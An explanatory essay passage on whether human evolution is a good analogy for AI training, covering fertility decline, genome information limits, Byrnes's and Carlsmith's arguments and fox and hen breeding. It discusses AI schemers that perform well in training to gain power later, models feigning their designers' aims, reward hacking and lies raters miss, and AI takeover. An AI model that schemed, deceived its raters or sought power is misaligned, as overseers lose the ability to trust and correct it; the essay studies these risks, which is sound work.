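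Biologists find it puzzling that people had fewer children as they grew richer, because animals generally reproduce more when resources are plentiful. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes how births in Europe fell from more than five per mother to fewer than three while living standards rose. In most European countries, the fall began in the second half of the nineteenth century, long before the contraceptive pill reached the market in 1960. Couples had older ways of limiting births and began to use them more, which suggests that the advantages of a small family had changed. The popular explanation, that people wanted sex all along and stopped having children once technology let them, is therefore too simple.

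### Smaller families and later descendants

A small family would not be a departure from fitness if it led to more descendants in the long run. Parents with fewer children can give each of them more food, education and inherited wealth, and richer children might have larger families. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence that Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries faced a trade-off between how many children they had and how well those children did later. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many researchers have argued that modern small families could be adaptive for this reason. In a modern economy, preparing a child for skilled work takes years of schooling, and siblings compete for their parents' money.

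The advantage would have to be large, though. Parents of two would have as many grandchildren as parents of four only if their children had twice as many children each.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. People from small families did better socially and economically for up to four generations, and the benefit was greatest when the original parents were well off. But these descendants did not have more children. Bolund (2017) summarises the same study as finding that the number of children strongly predicted long-term fitness. Large families did not reduce the survival, mating success or number of children of later generations, so parents with few children ended up with fewer descendants.

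This is some of the best evidence for the third premise of the evolution argument, that people now pursue proxies in ways that reduce their fitness. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Goodman worked, describes limiting family size as a strategic choice to help children and grandchildren succeed in modern society. On that reading, Swedish parents helped their children succeed, as selection had favoured them for wanting to do, but that success no longer led to more descendants.

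Studies of other societies support this interpretation. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* recounts that anthropologists have often found that richer and higher-ranking people have more children in small-scale societies. The relationship is far from universal, and it is often absent or reversed in populations that depend more on markets. Status could have been a proxy for fitness in many ancestral conditions and stopped being one in modern conditions, even though people want it as much as ever.

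The Swedish study covers one wealthy country with a generous welfare state, and Bolund notes that studies elsewhere have given conflicting results. Four peaceful generations may also be too few, because if wealth protects a family mainly during famines or wars, a lineage with fewer and richer members could still have more descendants after many centuries. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* gives another reason for caution. Researchers long assumed from low birth rates that people in industrial societies don't maximise fitness, which may be partly why they studied their behaviour less.

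*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several explanations of small families that remain open. One is "adaptive lag", the idea that selection never shaped human psychology to choose the best family size, because sex led to children anyway. Another is that parents invest in their children's skills, and in a wage economy there is no obvious point at which more investment stops bringing returns. Low fertility is bad for fitness under both explanations, but the first attributes it to too weak a wish for children as such, and the second to a strong wish for successful children where success has become very expensive.

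### Selection on family size today

Selection is still acting on humans, according to a British study described in Humanize's *‘Human Evolution’ Is a Misnomer* (2022), an opinion piece that quotes the study's lead researcher, David Hugh-Jones. The study found selection against genetic variants associated with high education and high earnings, and in favour of variants that are more common in people who become parents young.

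*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* found a different pattern. It compared brothers, using test scores from military conscription. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest had 0.14 more. The British study measured genetic variants and the Swedish one test scores, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to say what sort of people selection now favours.

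Natural selection could correct a low birth rate only slowly. Suppose 1 per cent of people inherit a disposition to have three children while everyone else has two, and that they pass it on as faithfully as microbes pass on their genes. The ratio of these people to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so they become a majority in the twelfth generation, after more than 300 years. Between two and three generations have passed since the pill became available, which would have raised their share from 1 per cent to between 2 and 3 per cent. Real inheritance is much less faithful, so the change would take longer.

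Judging evolution's success by present birth rates therefore means judging a process that has only begun to respond. Optimists and pessimists draw opposite lessons from this. In the comments on AI writer Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, one commenter calls natural selection error-correcting, since groups with few children will shrink and others will replace them. Another replies that culture changes faster than genes, so people may keep finding new ways to avoid the correction.

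The commenter who stresses culture has the better case for the next few centuries, because norms about family size have changed greatly within single lifetimes. Engineers can retrain an AI system faster than that, in days, but only if they notice the problem and still control the system.

### Eight billion people

Cannell's essay makes the most direct case that humans have succeeded by the measure of genetic fitness. Those who fear AI expect that as it becomes more capable, it will bring disaster to the people whose goals it should serve. The equivalent for evolution, he argues, would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. Humans instead multiplied, and he scores them at more than 10,000 for the number of copies of their genes, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. His estimate is reasonable, since there were 8.2 billion people in 2024, according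 to the United Nations, and there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

Cannell isn't troubled that most individuals fall short, because evolution produces many variants at once and most were always going to fail. He also thinks human motivation has several overlapping safeguards, so if one fails, others still lead to children. Some people consciously want descendants, as nobles did when they worried about their bloodlines. If everyone else stopped reproducing, the genes of such people would take over. *Biomimetic alignment* is hopeful for similar reasons and suggests that AI researchers study how selection has aligned animals' brains with their genes over 540 million years.

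Modern life, with its cities, schools and pensions, is very different from life in the ancestral environment, yet most people still fall in love, want children and spend decades looking after the ones they have. If the main drives still work after a change that large, a proxy need not fail as soon as conditions become unfamiliar.

Cannell's critics object that selection favours a larger share of the gene pool rather than a larger number of copies. A variant can spread by doing better than its rivals even while it reduces the whole population, as with the trees that shaded out the bushes. Cannell replies that humans score well on any reasonable measure and that selection also acts between groups and species. But the shares of all the variants in a population always add up to 100 per cent, whatever its size. A measure based on shares can therefore compare people with one another but can't rate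 humanity as a whole, so it doesn't support Cannell's claim of success or a claim of failure.

Cannell's historical evidence is also weak. He points out that nobody has found the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that stopped reproducing, as we might expect if intelligence often made species stop. But humans are the only species known to have developed a technological civilisation, so the record contains one case. He acknowledges another problem, that members of an extinct species would not be around to discuss it.

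In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests a broader standard. She argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, tools and ideas. Humans might spread to other stars and last for an extremely long time. That would be a remarkable result for creatures whose urges suited life 200,000 years ago, although she thinks there is also a large chance that humanity destroys itself first.

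One reply to Grace is that staying alive and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so the fact that humans do both doesn't show that they inherited evolution's criterion. A capable AI system would probably also be good at continuing to exist, whatever its goals, and that wouldn't reassure people worried about AI.

### What people trade away

Soares starts from what individuals care about. He considers it uncontroversial that people regularly give up some fitness for other things, such as art and good food. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job better by calculating where you would find safety and food. He expects you to refuse. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted only inclusive fitness would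 be delighted to accept.

People's love for their children does not refute Soares, who agrees that it exists but thinks it would survive the move from DNA to computers that Davis's pessimist predicts.

He also accepts the reasonable objection that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would have found it already. This holds best for environments in which selection had time to work. In modern Sweden, a somewhat stronger wish for a third or fourth child would have greatly increased fitness.

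The imagined offers are good evidence about what people want, but they don't measure how much fitness people lose in practice. Nobody has received such an offer, and someone who would refuse both could still have many children.

Soares's bleak conclusion about an AI that values goodness only as much as people value fitness depends on a further claim. He argues that two goals that agree in ordinary circumstances can lead to very different actions when someone has the power to pursue one of them to an extreme. The history of wealth and family size gives this some support. As people gained more control over their lives, the gap between the number of children they had and the number they could have had widened. This is only one trend, however, and selection might reverse it in a larger population with the same wishes.

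Cannell and Soares also disagree about how many AI systems will matter. Cannell expects many, each with somewhat different goals. He thinks their partial concern for people would add up, while their selfish aims would conflict. He concedes that his comparison fails if a single system suddenly takes control, which he likens to giving one medieval person magical power over the world. He guesses a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he considers the remaining risk high.

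### Three yardsticks

Much of this dispute comes from measuring the same record in different ways:

| Yardstick | How humans have done | Equivalent question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and numbers of the species | Over eight billion people, with no sign of extinction through low fertility so far | Do systems of this kind keep running and spreading? |
| Descendants compared with what was attainable | About 2 births per woman, when 10 are possible | How well does it score on its training criterion in new conditions, compared with the best it could do? |
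| Explicit aim | Almost nobody aims at inclusive fitness | Does it pursue the criterion for its own sake? |

The second premise of the evolution argument, that humans pursue things other than fitness, is true if judged by what people explicitly aim for. It would be true even if everyone had ten children, and the evidence on siblings shows that knowing the facts may do little to change it. The third premise, about the harm to fitness, has to be judged by comparing the fitness people achieved with what they could have achieved. The Swedish data support the premise on that comparison, but the diet and kibbutz cases add less support than people often suppose.

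Species survival is relevant to how bad the consequences are, though it is the wrong measure for either premise. So far, the human population has grown very large despite humans' indifference to fitness. The United Nations gives an 80 per cent probability that it will peak within this century, but a peak need not lead to extinction.

Falling short of what is attainable can also have very different consequences. Women worldwide have about a fifth as many births as married Hutterite women had. If an AI system achieved a fifth of the good that advanced technology could do for people, life might still be far better than it is now. But a family line has a threshold, the replacement rate, below which it shrinks. At Thailand's rate of 0.87 births per woman, each generation is about 41 per cent as large as the one before, and after five generations about 1 per cent of the original number remain.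 A couple with one child may love that child as much as a couple with three love theirs, but if their descendants keep having the same number of children as they did, the first line shrinks and the second grows. Whether an AI's partial concern for people would have a similar threshold depends on what else it wanted and how much those things competed with human needs, neither of which can be inferred from birth rates.

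## Genes, brains and the two levels of human learning

Selection can change how many children people want only by changing which genes are common, and genes affect what people want indirectly. Genes build a brain that finds some things rewarding from the start, such as sugar and relief from pain, and the brain then learns from experience what to pursue. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will act. Critics of the evolution argument often cite this difference. If this difference explains why people never acquired genetic fitness as a goal, the same failure need not occur in AI.

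### How much a genome can specify

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four chemicals, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky and Soares give this figure in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and add that a lot of it is repetitive junk. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves less than a tenth of the sequence, which would leave under 75 megabytes.

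The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If the genome listed every connection, it would need about 36 bits per synapse just to identify which of some 86 billion neurons it leads to. The full list would take up 450 terabytes, 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Genes therefore supply general rules for growing a brain, and experience and chance settle most of the detail. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that a few thousand lines of simplified program code could describe our inborn reward circuitry. Describing everything an adult likes and desires might take millions or billions of lines.

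Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the human genome. Training adjusts all of them directly.

These figures treat the genome like a computer file. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) warns that the genome is not the blueprint or algorithm many biologists had imagined. DNA does nothing without a cell around it, so a newborn inherits more than the sequence. But the gap between genome and brain is so large that even a tenfold error in the figures would hardly matter.

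### Bits per generation

Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. In 1957, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many individuals must die because they lack a variant ("selective deaths") before it spreads to the whole population. Stronger selection makes these deaths happen in fewer generations but does not change their total. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts, the geneticist Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this total equals the information the genome gains.

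Suppose one microbe in 1,024 carries a variant, and selection spreads it to all of them. Selection has picked out something that had a share of 1/1,024, which amounts to log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The selective deaths add up to ln 1,024, or about 6.9 times the size of the population. In 1961, Kimura assumed selective deaths equal to about a fifth of the population in each generation, which gives

0.2 / ln 2 = 0.29 bits per generation

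On this basis he estimated that selection had accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared.

Later models allow information to accumulate faster. In a 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay modelled a species with G genes, each with a good and a bad version, in which the fitter half of the offspring survive. With mutation alone, the species gains about one bit per generation. Sex can combine good versions from two parents, which raises the gain to roughly the square root of G, or about 140 bits for 20,000 genes. In 2022, Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik proved a more general upper limit, the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, which allows even faster gains in large populations. Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection on our ancestors could add only "a handful"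 of bits per generation, which is closer to Kimura's figure than to MacKay's figure for sexual reproduction.

Each training step for Llama yields 405 billion slopes, but they all come from the same batch of text, which limits how much the model can learn from them. If the batch contains a million fragments, and each carries two bits that the model could not predict, the model can learn at most roughly two million bits from it, which is still more than ten thousand times MacKay's 140 bits.

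Reinforcement learning can be much closer to selection in how little information each attempt provides. If the only feedback on a long task is pass or fail, each attempt supplies at most one bit, however many parameters change afterwards. The difference in bits is therefore mainly between selection and learning from text.

### The genome as training code

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the usual comparison puts the genome in the wrong place. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares it to the code that engineers write to train a network:

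| In humans | Usual analogy | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing the code, perhaps with an automated search for a few settings |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward |
| Within-lifetime learning | Whatever the network learns while in use | Gradient descent |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The network in use | The trained network |

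Byrnes was trying to forecast how people would build AI with human-level general intelligence. Evolution would be a good guide only if an automated search discovered the learning algorithm, as natural selection discovered the one in the brain. He thought this unlikely, because automated search suits programs that need little computation and are too complicated for a person to write, such as those that recognise objects in pictures. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they rest on a few simple principles, and people invented all the well-known ones. People can borrow ideas from the brain without copying the process that produced it, as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds.

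Pope and Turner developed a related view, shard theory, in 2022. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. If they and Byrnes are right, people's indifference to genetic fitness shows what can happen when selection designs a reward system, but shows little about what a learner does with its rewards. In that case, we should study how children and adults come to value things to find that out.

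People's learned goals don't perfectly match their inborn rewards either. A person can know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding and have no wish to try it. Two people with much the same inborn rewards can grow up to be a monk and a gambler. The "can" version of the evolution argument therefore still holds under the rival mapping, since a learned goal can also differ from the reward that shaped it within one lifetime. But the rival mapping does make the designer more important, because selection could affect people's goals only through genes, whereas engineers choose the criterion at the level where a network's goals form.

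Today's language models partly fit both mappings. They learn from the text in their context while their parameters stay fixed, and a model that reasons at length about a problem can end up with ideas it did not have at the start. In the usual analogy, this corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Byrnes knew that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do something like this, but he doubted it was the right sort of learning for human-level AI. Models can now work through far longer tasks this way, which makes the usual analogy more relevant than it was in 2021.

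The proportions are very different from those in humans, though. A person starts with at most 750 megabytes of genome and ends up with 100 trillion synapses that experience has helped to shape. Death then erases this learning, as Pope points out, and only genetic changes and whatever other people have picked up are passed on. A language model starts with hundreds of gigabytes of trained parameters, and even a million fragments of new text add only about four megabytes. Nearly all of its knowledge, and presumably most of its goals, come from the parameters, which the training criterion acts on. This favours the critics for now, but a system that kept learning for years after its release would be more like a person.

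### How genes could refer to a thought

Turner gave another reason to distrust the usual analogy in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). It is hard to find the part of a trained network that represents trees, and Turner argues that it is hard for genes to target a concept in a brain for much the same reason. The idea of death forms as a child learns, probably not in a predictable part of the brain. Genes therefore can't lay down a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, and they must also be unable to specify many other values directly. At the end of the version on his own site, TurnTrout, he admits that he could not explain why people almost always care about other people if genes can't reward thoughts about them.

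One reply is that genes could use examples to find a concept in the brain. They might encode a rough likeness of a few trees, and the growing brain could then connect a response to whichever neurons react most strongly to those likenesses. Another reply is that genes don't need to find a concept at all. If a variant happens to build a slightly different brain that does better, the variant spreads, whatever the mechanism.

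The second reply describes selection correctly, but it doesn't show that the useful variant exists. The cues by which people recognise siblings suggest how genes can act on a learned idea indirectly. These cues attach feelings to a particular person whom the brain has learned to recognise, which leads to mistakes when the cues are misleading.

Gradient descent works backwards from the error through the whole network, so it can strengthen the link between a learned concept and an action without needing a cue, even if nobody knows where in the network the concept is. But engineers may not know which concept it has linked more strongly to the action. For example, an answer that pleases a rater could come from the concept of helping the user or from the concept of pleasing raters.

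### Why Byrnes is still pessimistic

Byrnes rejects the evolution analogy but is no less worried about AI. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) retells human history to fit his own mapping. A demigod called Ev, who is clever but not all-knowing, designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food when hungry and an interest in new places. After testing them in the Africa of the time and adjusting a few settings, she leaves and returns in 2025.

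Her drives still work, but she could hardly have guessed what people would do with them. Some people satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors, and others care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. People have also started to alter her design where it doesn't suit them, with drugs that reduce their appetite or help them concentrate. According to Byrnes, many inventions, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl, act on inborn drives more directly than anything that came before. He calls this reward hacking, and although individuals often resist it, he thinks that cultures tend to drift towards it as their technology improves.

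Evolution also could not make fitness an explicit goal, which did little harm until people could remake their surroundings. Byrnes expects an AI's behavior to surprise the engineers who write its rewards in the same way, because a system that works things out for itself will find options nobody tested.

Byrnes considers the objection that engineers, unlike Ev, can examine a network from the inside, test it in artificial settings and supervise it while it works. He agrees that supervision "really changes the mental image", since Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years. But he expects people eventually to build systems that develop new ideas without a human checking each step. He also doubts that testing beforehand can give much confidence. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has no idea what humanity will be like in future. He says only that plans to build the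 right goal into an AI explicitly are "not completely certain to cause human extinction".

A commenter objected that Ev gave her humans a much cruder specification than language models receive. The models learn from millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions, from court judgments and from thousands of philosophy books. Another commenter connected this difference to the limited size of the genome. Genes must encode inborn rewards, so those rewards have to respond to simple sensations such as sweetness, and goals tied to sensations fail more easily in new surroundings than goals expressed in concepts. An engineer can instead use a second large network to judge whether an answer was honest.

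Byrnes replied to the first commenter that present models can't settle the matter, because his argument concerns systems that keep learning by themselves without limit, which he thinks do not exist yet. This is consistent, but it means that neither good nor bad behaviour in present models is evidence about his forecast. His argument then rests on a story about an imaginary designer, and Byrnes himself says that anyone can fill in the designer's wishes as they like. The story makes surprises seem likely but gives much less reason to think that they would be disastrous. For that, Byrnes relies on further arguments about how much an independent learner could change. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been struck by how capable Anthropic's programming assistant had become while remaining friendly and open to correction, but Byrnes still gave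 a high probability of doom.

### Goals that nobody could have had

Evolution could not make people want inclusive fitness because no one had thought of it. Yudkowsky made the same observation in an early essay, reprinted in Read the Sequences, a collection of his writing. He notes that people first thought of natural selection less than two centuries ago, and that inclusive fitness is an even subtler idea.

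The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this fact against Yudkowsky and Soares. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that selection could not have pointed human motives at fitness. A language model, however, has to learn early in training what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" to predict what they write. Engineers can then build on these concepts when they train it to behave well. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, claims only that having the concepts makes human-like motives more likely. He accepts that a system can understand honesty perfectly and not care about it.

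One reply is that our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness but had a very good substitute, because they knew what grandchildren were. Someone who planned his whole life around having as many grandchildren as possible would have come much closer to maximising fitness than someone who also wanted comfort, status and interesting things to do. Selection never made this the main desire of most people, so the missing concept can't be the full explanation.

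The reply is right, and two earlier arguments help explain the rest. If Turner is correct, even once the idea of a grandchild existed in people's brains, genes still needed some way to attach a strong desire to it. And if the economists' models are right, a single-minded wish for grandchildren might have produced fewer of them.

Language models don't face the first two obstacles. They have the concepts, and gradient descent can connect a concept to behaviour wherever it is represented in the network. The third obstacle can remain in another form, because training has to reward acting on the right concept more than acting on competing ones. Ratings that favour flattery don't do this, even if the model can reliably distinguish flattery from what is good for the user.

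### Selection on minds that understand selection

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers what selection would favour if people knew about inclusive fitness. He imagines that technology stops at its present level and selection continues for a vastly longer time, and he describes three kinds of people who might come to dominate. The first would value inclusive fitness for its own sake. The second would value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about fitness. The third would have other long-term aims and would raise large families to gain power for their cause.

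People of this last kind correspond to what Carlsmith calls schemers, AI systems that score well in training in order to gain power later for themselves or other AIs.

Carlsmith then changes the experiment to make it more like machine learning. Selection now acts directly on whole brains that already contain every relevant concept, instead of on genes that build brains that learn. He says it would be even better to imagine that selection had acted on brains from the beginning, since human values might then have been quite different by the time anyone understood evolution.

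He isn't confident about who would win. While selection lasts, all three kinds of people can have equally large families, just as learners with different weights on doors and redness had the same loss. Removing the genome and supplying the concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned goal will match the criterion.

Carlsmith gives a reason to worry about schemers in particular. Many different long-term aims would give someone a motive to raise a large family, so at least one of them is probably close to what the person already wants. He finds it plausible that groups with long-term aims would eventually dominate, and says that many of the groups closest to maximising reproduction today seem to be somewhat like this.

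But gradient descent moves in small steps, and each step has to improve the score. No tiny change to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him plan for the distant future, and a slightly longer outlook might bring no advantage. Early training should also leave a system fairly near the goal it rewards. If a model has learned to collect round gold objects when the reward was for gold coins, the easiest correction may be to make it care about coins. Carlsmith doesn't think these points rule schemers out, because a network has so many parameters that intuitions about which small steps are possible may be unreliable.

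Pretending may also make an AI worse at its task. Carlsmith describes two applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to give the wages to animal charities, while the other simply enjoys the work. The second will probably do the job better, because the first will handle the animals less roughly and find the place distressing. If an AI's values and abilities are similarly mixed together, training would tend to favour the system that wants to do the task. An AI that keeps its aims separate from its skills would not have this disadvantage, and nobody yet knows how separate an AI's aims and skills are.

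The thought experiment also shows that the missing-concept argument is only partly reassuring. A language model can use what it has read about AI training to adopt its designers' aims, but also to pretend to share those aims for reasons of its own.

### Did a small genome make people honest?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but they draw the opposite conclusion from the critics. In their account, our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Genes had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so a simple solution was to build people who really were good friends. They explain honesty similarly. People had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, and a real attachment to honesty made them seem so. A large network, however, has room for a huge number of conversational patterns,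 so it can seem friendly and honest in training without being either. They argue that running gradient descent in an imitation of a hunter-gatherer tribe would not help, because even natural selection would probably not produce the same kindness twice.

They make a related "wild guess" about how language models of 2024 worked. Llama 3.1 405B does billions of operations in parallel, but at most about 500 steps in sequence for each fragment of text it produces. They therefore imagine it as an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns with some deeper structure. They add that models from 2025 already seemed less shallow.

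The bottleneck can't have produced honesty by itself. Lions also grow from a small genome, yet they routinely kill other lions' cubs, as Yudkowsky and Soares mention. Human friendship must also have depended on how our ancestors lived. And sincere honesty wasn't the only solution that would fit in a few genes. Genes could have made it rewarding to be trusted, and the brain could then have learned when lying is useful. A small genome doesn't limit what a brain can learn about deception, and plenty of people do lie when they think they will get away with it.

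Their point about timing is better. If people needed to seem honest before they could calculate the risks of lying, an inborn dislike of lying would have helped them. But this explanation depends more on our ancestors' limited intelligence than on the size of their genome. It also makes the analogy fit AI less well, because a language model has read many stories about successful and unsuccessful lies before anyone trains it to be honest.

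Networks have a bottleneck too, though a wider one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, which take up some 60 terabytes, more than 70 times the size of the model. The model could not have stored all that text, so it had to find general patterns. These include patterns in how both honest people and liars write, because both help to predict human writing. But as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a system need not become drunk to predict what drunk people say. Similarly, the pressure to compress text teaches a model what honesty is but does not give it a reason to be honest.

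Later training may work differently, because it starts from a model that can already write as an honest person would. Strengthening this ability could be a smaller change than storing a long list of situations in which lying succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent still somewhat favors simple solutions. We need experiments to test whether this preference is strong enough to produce honesty, because we can't infer that from the size of the genome.

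A deeper problem is that a small genome favours any simple drive that works, whether or not we admire it. The limit on genome size that may have encouraged real friendship also gave people a craving for sweetness instead of an understanding of nutrition. Sincere honesty is also only a proxy for reproductive success. Someone who lied only when it was safe and advantageous, and who judged those occasions correctly, would have left more descendants than a sincerely honest person. On this account, we like honesty and friendship, but they result from a limit that made people pursue their training criterion, reproductive success, less faithfully.

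Without such a tight bottleneck, training should be able to fit its criterion more closely, at least in the conditions it covers. If the people who rate answers could always recognise a lie, this closer fit would favour honesty. In practice they reward answers that seem honest, and a large network has enough capacity to learn which lies they miss. So Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that we can't expect AI to become honest in the way people did. But the danger they identify here comes largely from a system fitting a flawed criterion too well, whereas human sugar cravings and contraception are examples of a poor fit to evolution's criterion.

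A mind very unlike ours is not necessarily dangerous in every respect. Carlsmith compares the problem to image recognition, where programs make some mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use on new pictures. Similarly, an AI might refuse to seize power for reasons people would find very strange, and it would be safe as long as those reasons held. He hopes this will be enough for AI systems of intermediate ability, but says relying on it with systems smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous".

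## Selective breeding as a closer comparison

In selective breeding, a human chooses which traits to select for and controls the environment. Breeders have often wanted friendly animals and got them, whereas nobody was trying to make people honest when natural selection shaped them. Like breeders, engineers who train an AI system choose what to score, watch the results and change the conditions if they dislike them. Some critics of the evolution argument therefore think dogs and farm animals are a better guide to AI training than the human sweet tooth.

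Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a short version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for machine learning, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to let others correct them). He thinks they would quite likely stay that way across the range of behaviour we see in people today. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at abilities very far beyond ours.

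This last claim depends on the breeders improving along with the people they breed, so that they never have to judge anyone much more capable than themselves. Christiano expects AI development to be similarly gradual, with developers continuing to train their systems as they become more intelligent. Good behaviour then wouldn't have to survive one huge jump in ability without further training.

He calls the conclusion tentative and also thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the essay was "pretty uncertain" about what breeding corrigible humans would produce. Nobody has tried breeding humans this way, but people have run similar experiments on animals.

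### Foxes bred for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, his team started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. They tested how each fox reacted to a person and bred only the friendliest, about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation. They left the foxes untrained and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

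Selection this strict can change a trait quickly. Breeders predict the change with a one-trait version of Lande's equation:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that responds to selection. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5 per cent of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20 per cent of females average 1.40. Both parents contribute equally, so S is the average of the two, 1.73. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the fox experiment after Belyaev, put the heritability at about 0.35 in a 1999 account. Average tameness should then rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or six standard deviations in ten generations. Only about one fox in a billion in the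 original population would have been that tame. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because selection uses up variation, but the calculation shows how breeding can move a trait far beyond its original range.

The breeders selected for tameness, and the animals became tamer. Trut reported that 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which sought out people and licked them as dogs do. That share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and to between 70 and 80 per cent by the late 1990s.

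They also reported changes they had not selected for. White spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations, according to *The domestication of the larynx*. *Human Social Evolution* adds shorter legs and snouts, less seasonal mating and a less active hormonal response to stress. Biologists call these traits the "domestication syndrome", and many domestic animals have some of them. The syndrome looks like an example of the covariance in Lande's equation, through which selection on one trait also changes others.

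The evidence for the syndrome is weaker than the popular story suggests. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to eastern Canada. Their ancestors included foxes from Prince Edward Island that farmers had valued for their fur and their ability to breed in captivity, and a 1922 photograph shows a farmer there holding an apparently tame fox. Elinor Karlsson, a co-author of the paper, told Science News that the traits were "actually preexisting in the population" (*Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*). Trut disputes her argument, though she accepts that a small share of the farm foxes, under 10 per cent, were not very fearful or aggressive to begin with.

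The Siberian researchers also bred a line of foxes for aggression. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that domestication traits appeared in that line too, so breeding in cages may have caused some of them. Skull comparisons, though based on small samples, also found larger differences between wild and farmed foxes than between farmed foxes with and without selection for tameness. Defenders of the syndrome answer that selecting wild-caught rats for tameness produced similar side effects. But in an older experiment, captive rats developed some of the traits without being selected for tameness. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of Lord and colleagues' points about the foxes' origins but calls their test of what counts as a domestication trait too strict.

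The critics do not doubt that Belyaev bred tamer foxes, as ScienceAlert notes. The founding stock also matters to the comparison with AI. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the fast response in the first ten generations strongly suggests that selection acted on genetic variation the founders already had. Belyaev's team took a disposition that a few foxes already showed and made it much stronger and more common.

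*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* objects to Christiano's thought experiment by arguing that breeding friendly humans might be much easier than aligning AI, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AI does not. The objection is weaker for present language models, which can imitate kind and honest people before any reinforcement begins. Engineers therefore start with something like Belyaev's few calm foxes, but they have no examples of how a friendly system behaves when it is far more capable than any person.

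### Hens that attack their cage-mates

Breeders can also get animals other than the ones they wanted because they scored the wrong thing. Suppose four hens share a cage. A calm hen lays five eggs a week and a bully lays six, but each bully makes every other hen lay one fewer.

| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per calm hen | Eggs per bully | Eggs from the whole cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | 20 |
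| 1 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | – | 3 | 12 |

In every mixed cage, a bully lays two more eggs than a calm hen, so a farmer who always breeds from the best layers in mixed cages will end up with bullies and 12 eggs per cage. Breeding from the best cages instead will produce calm hens and 20 eggs per cage.

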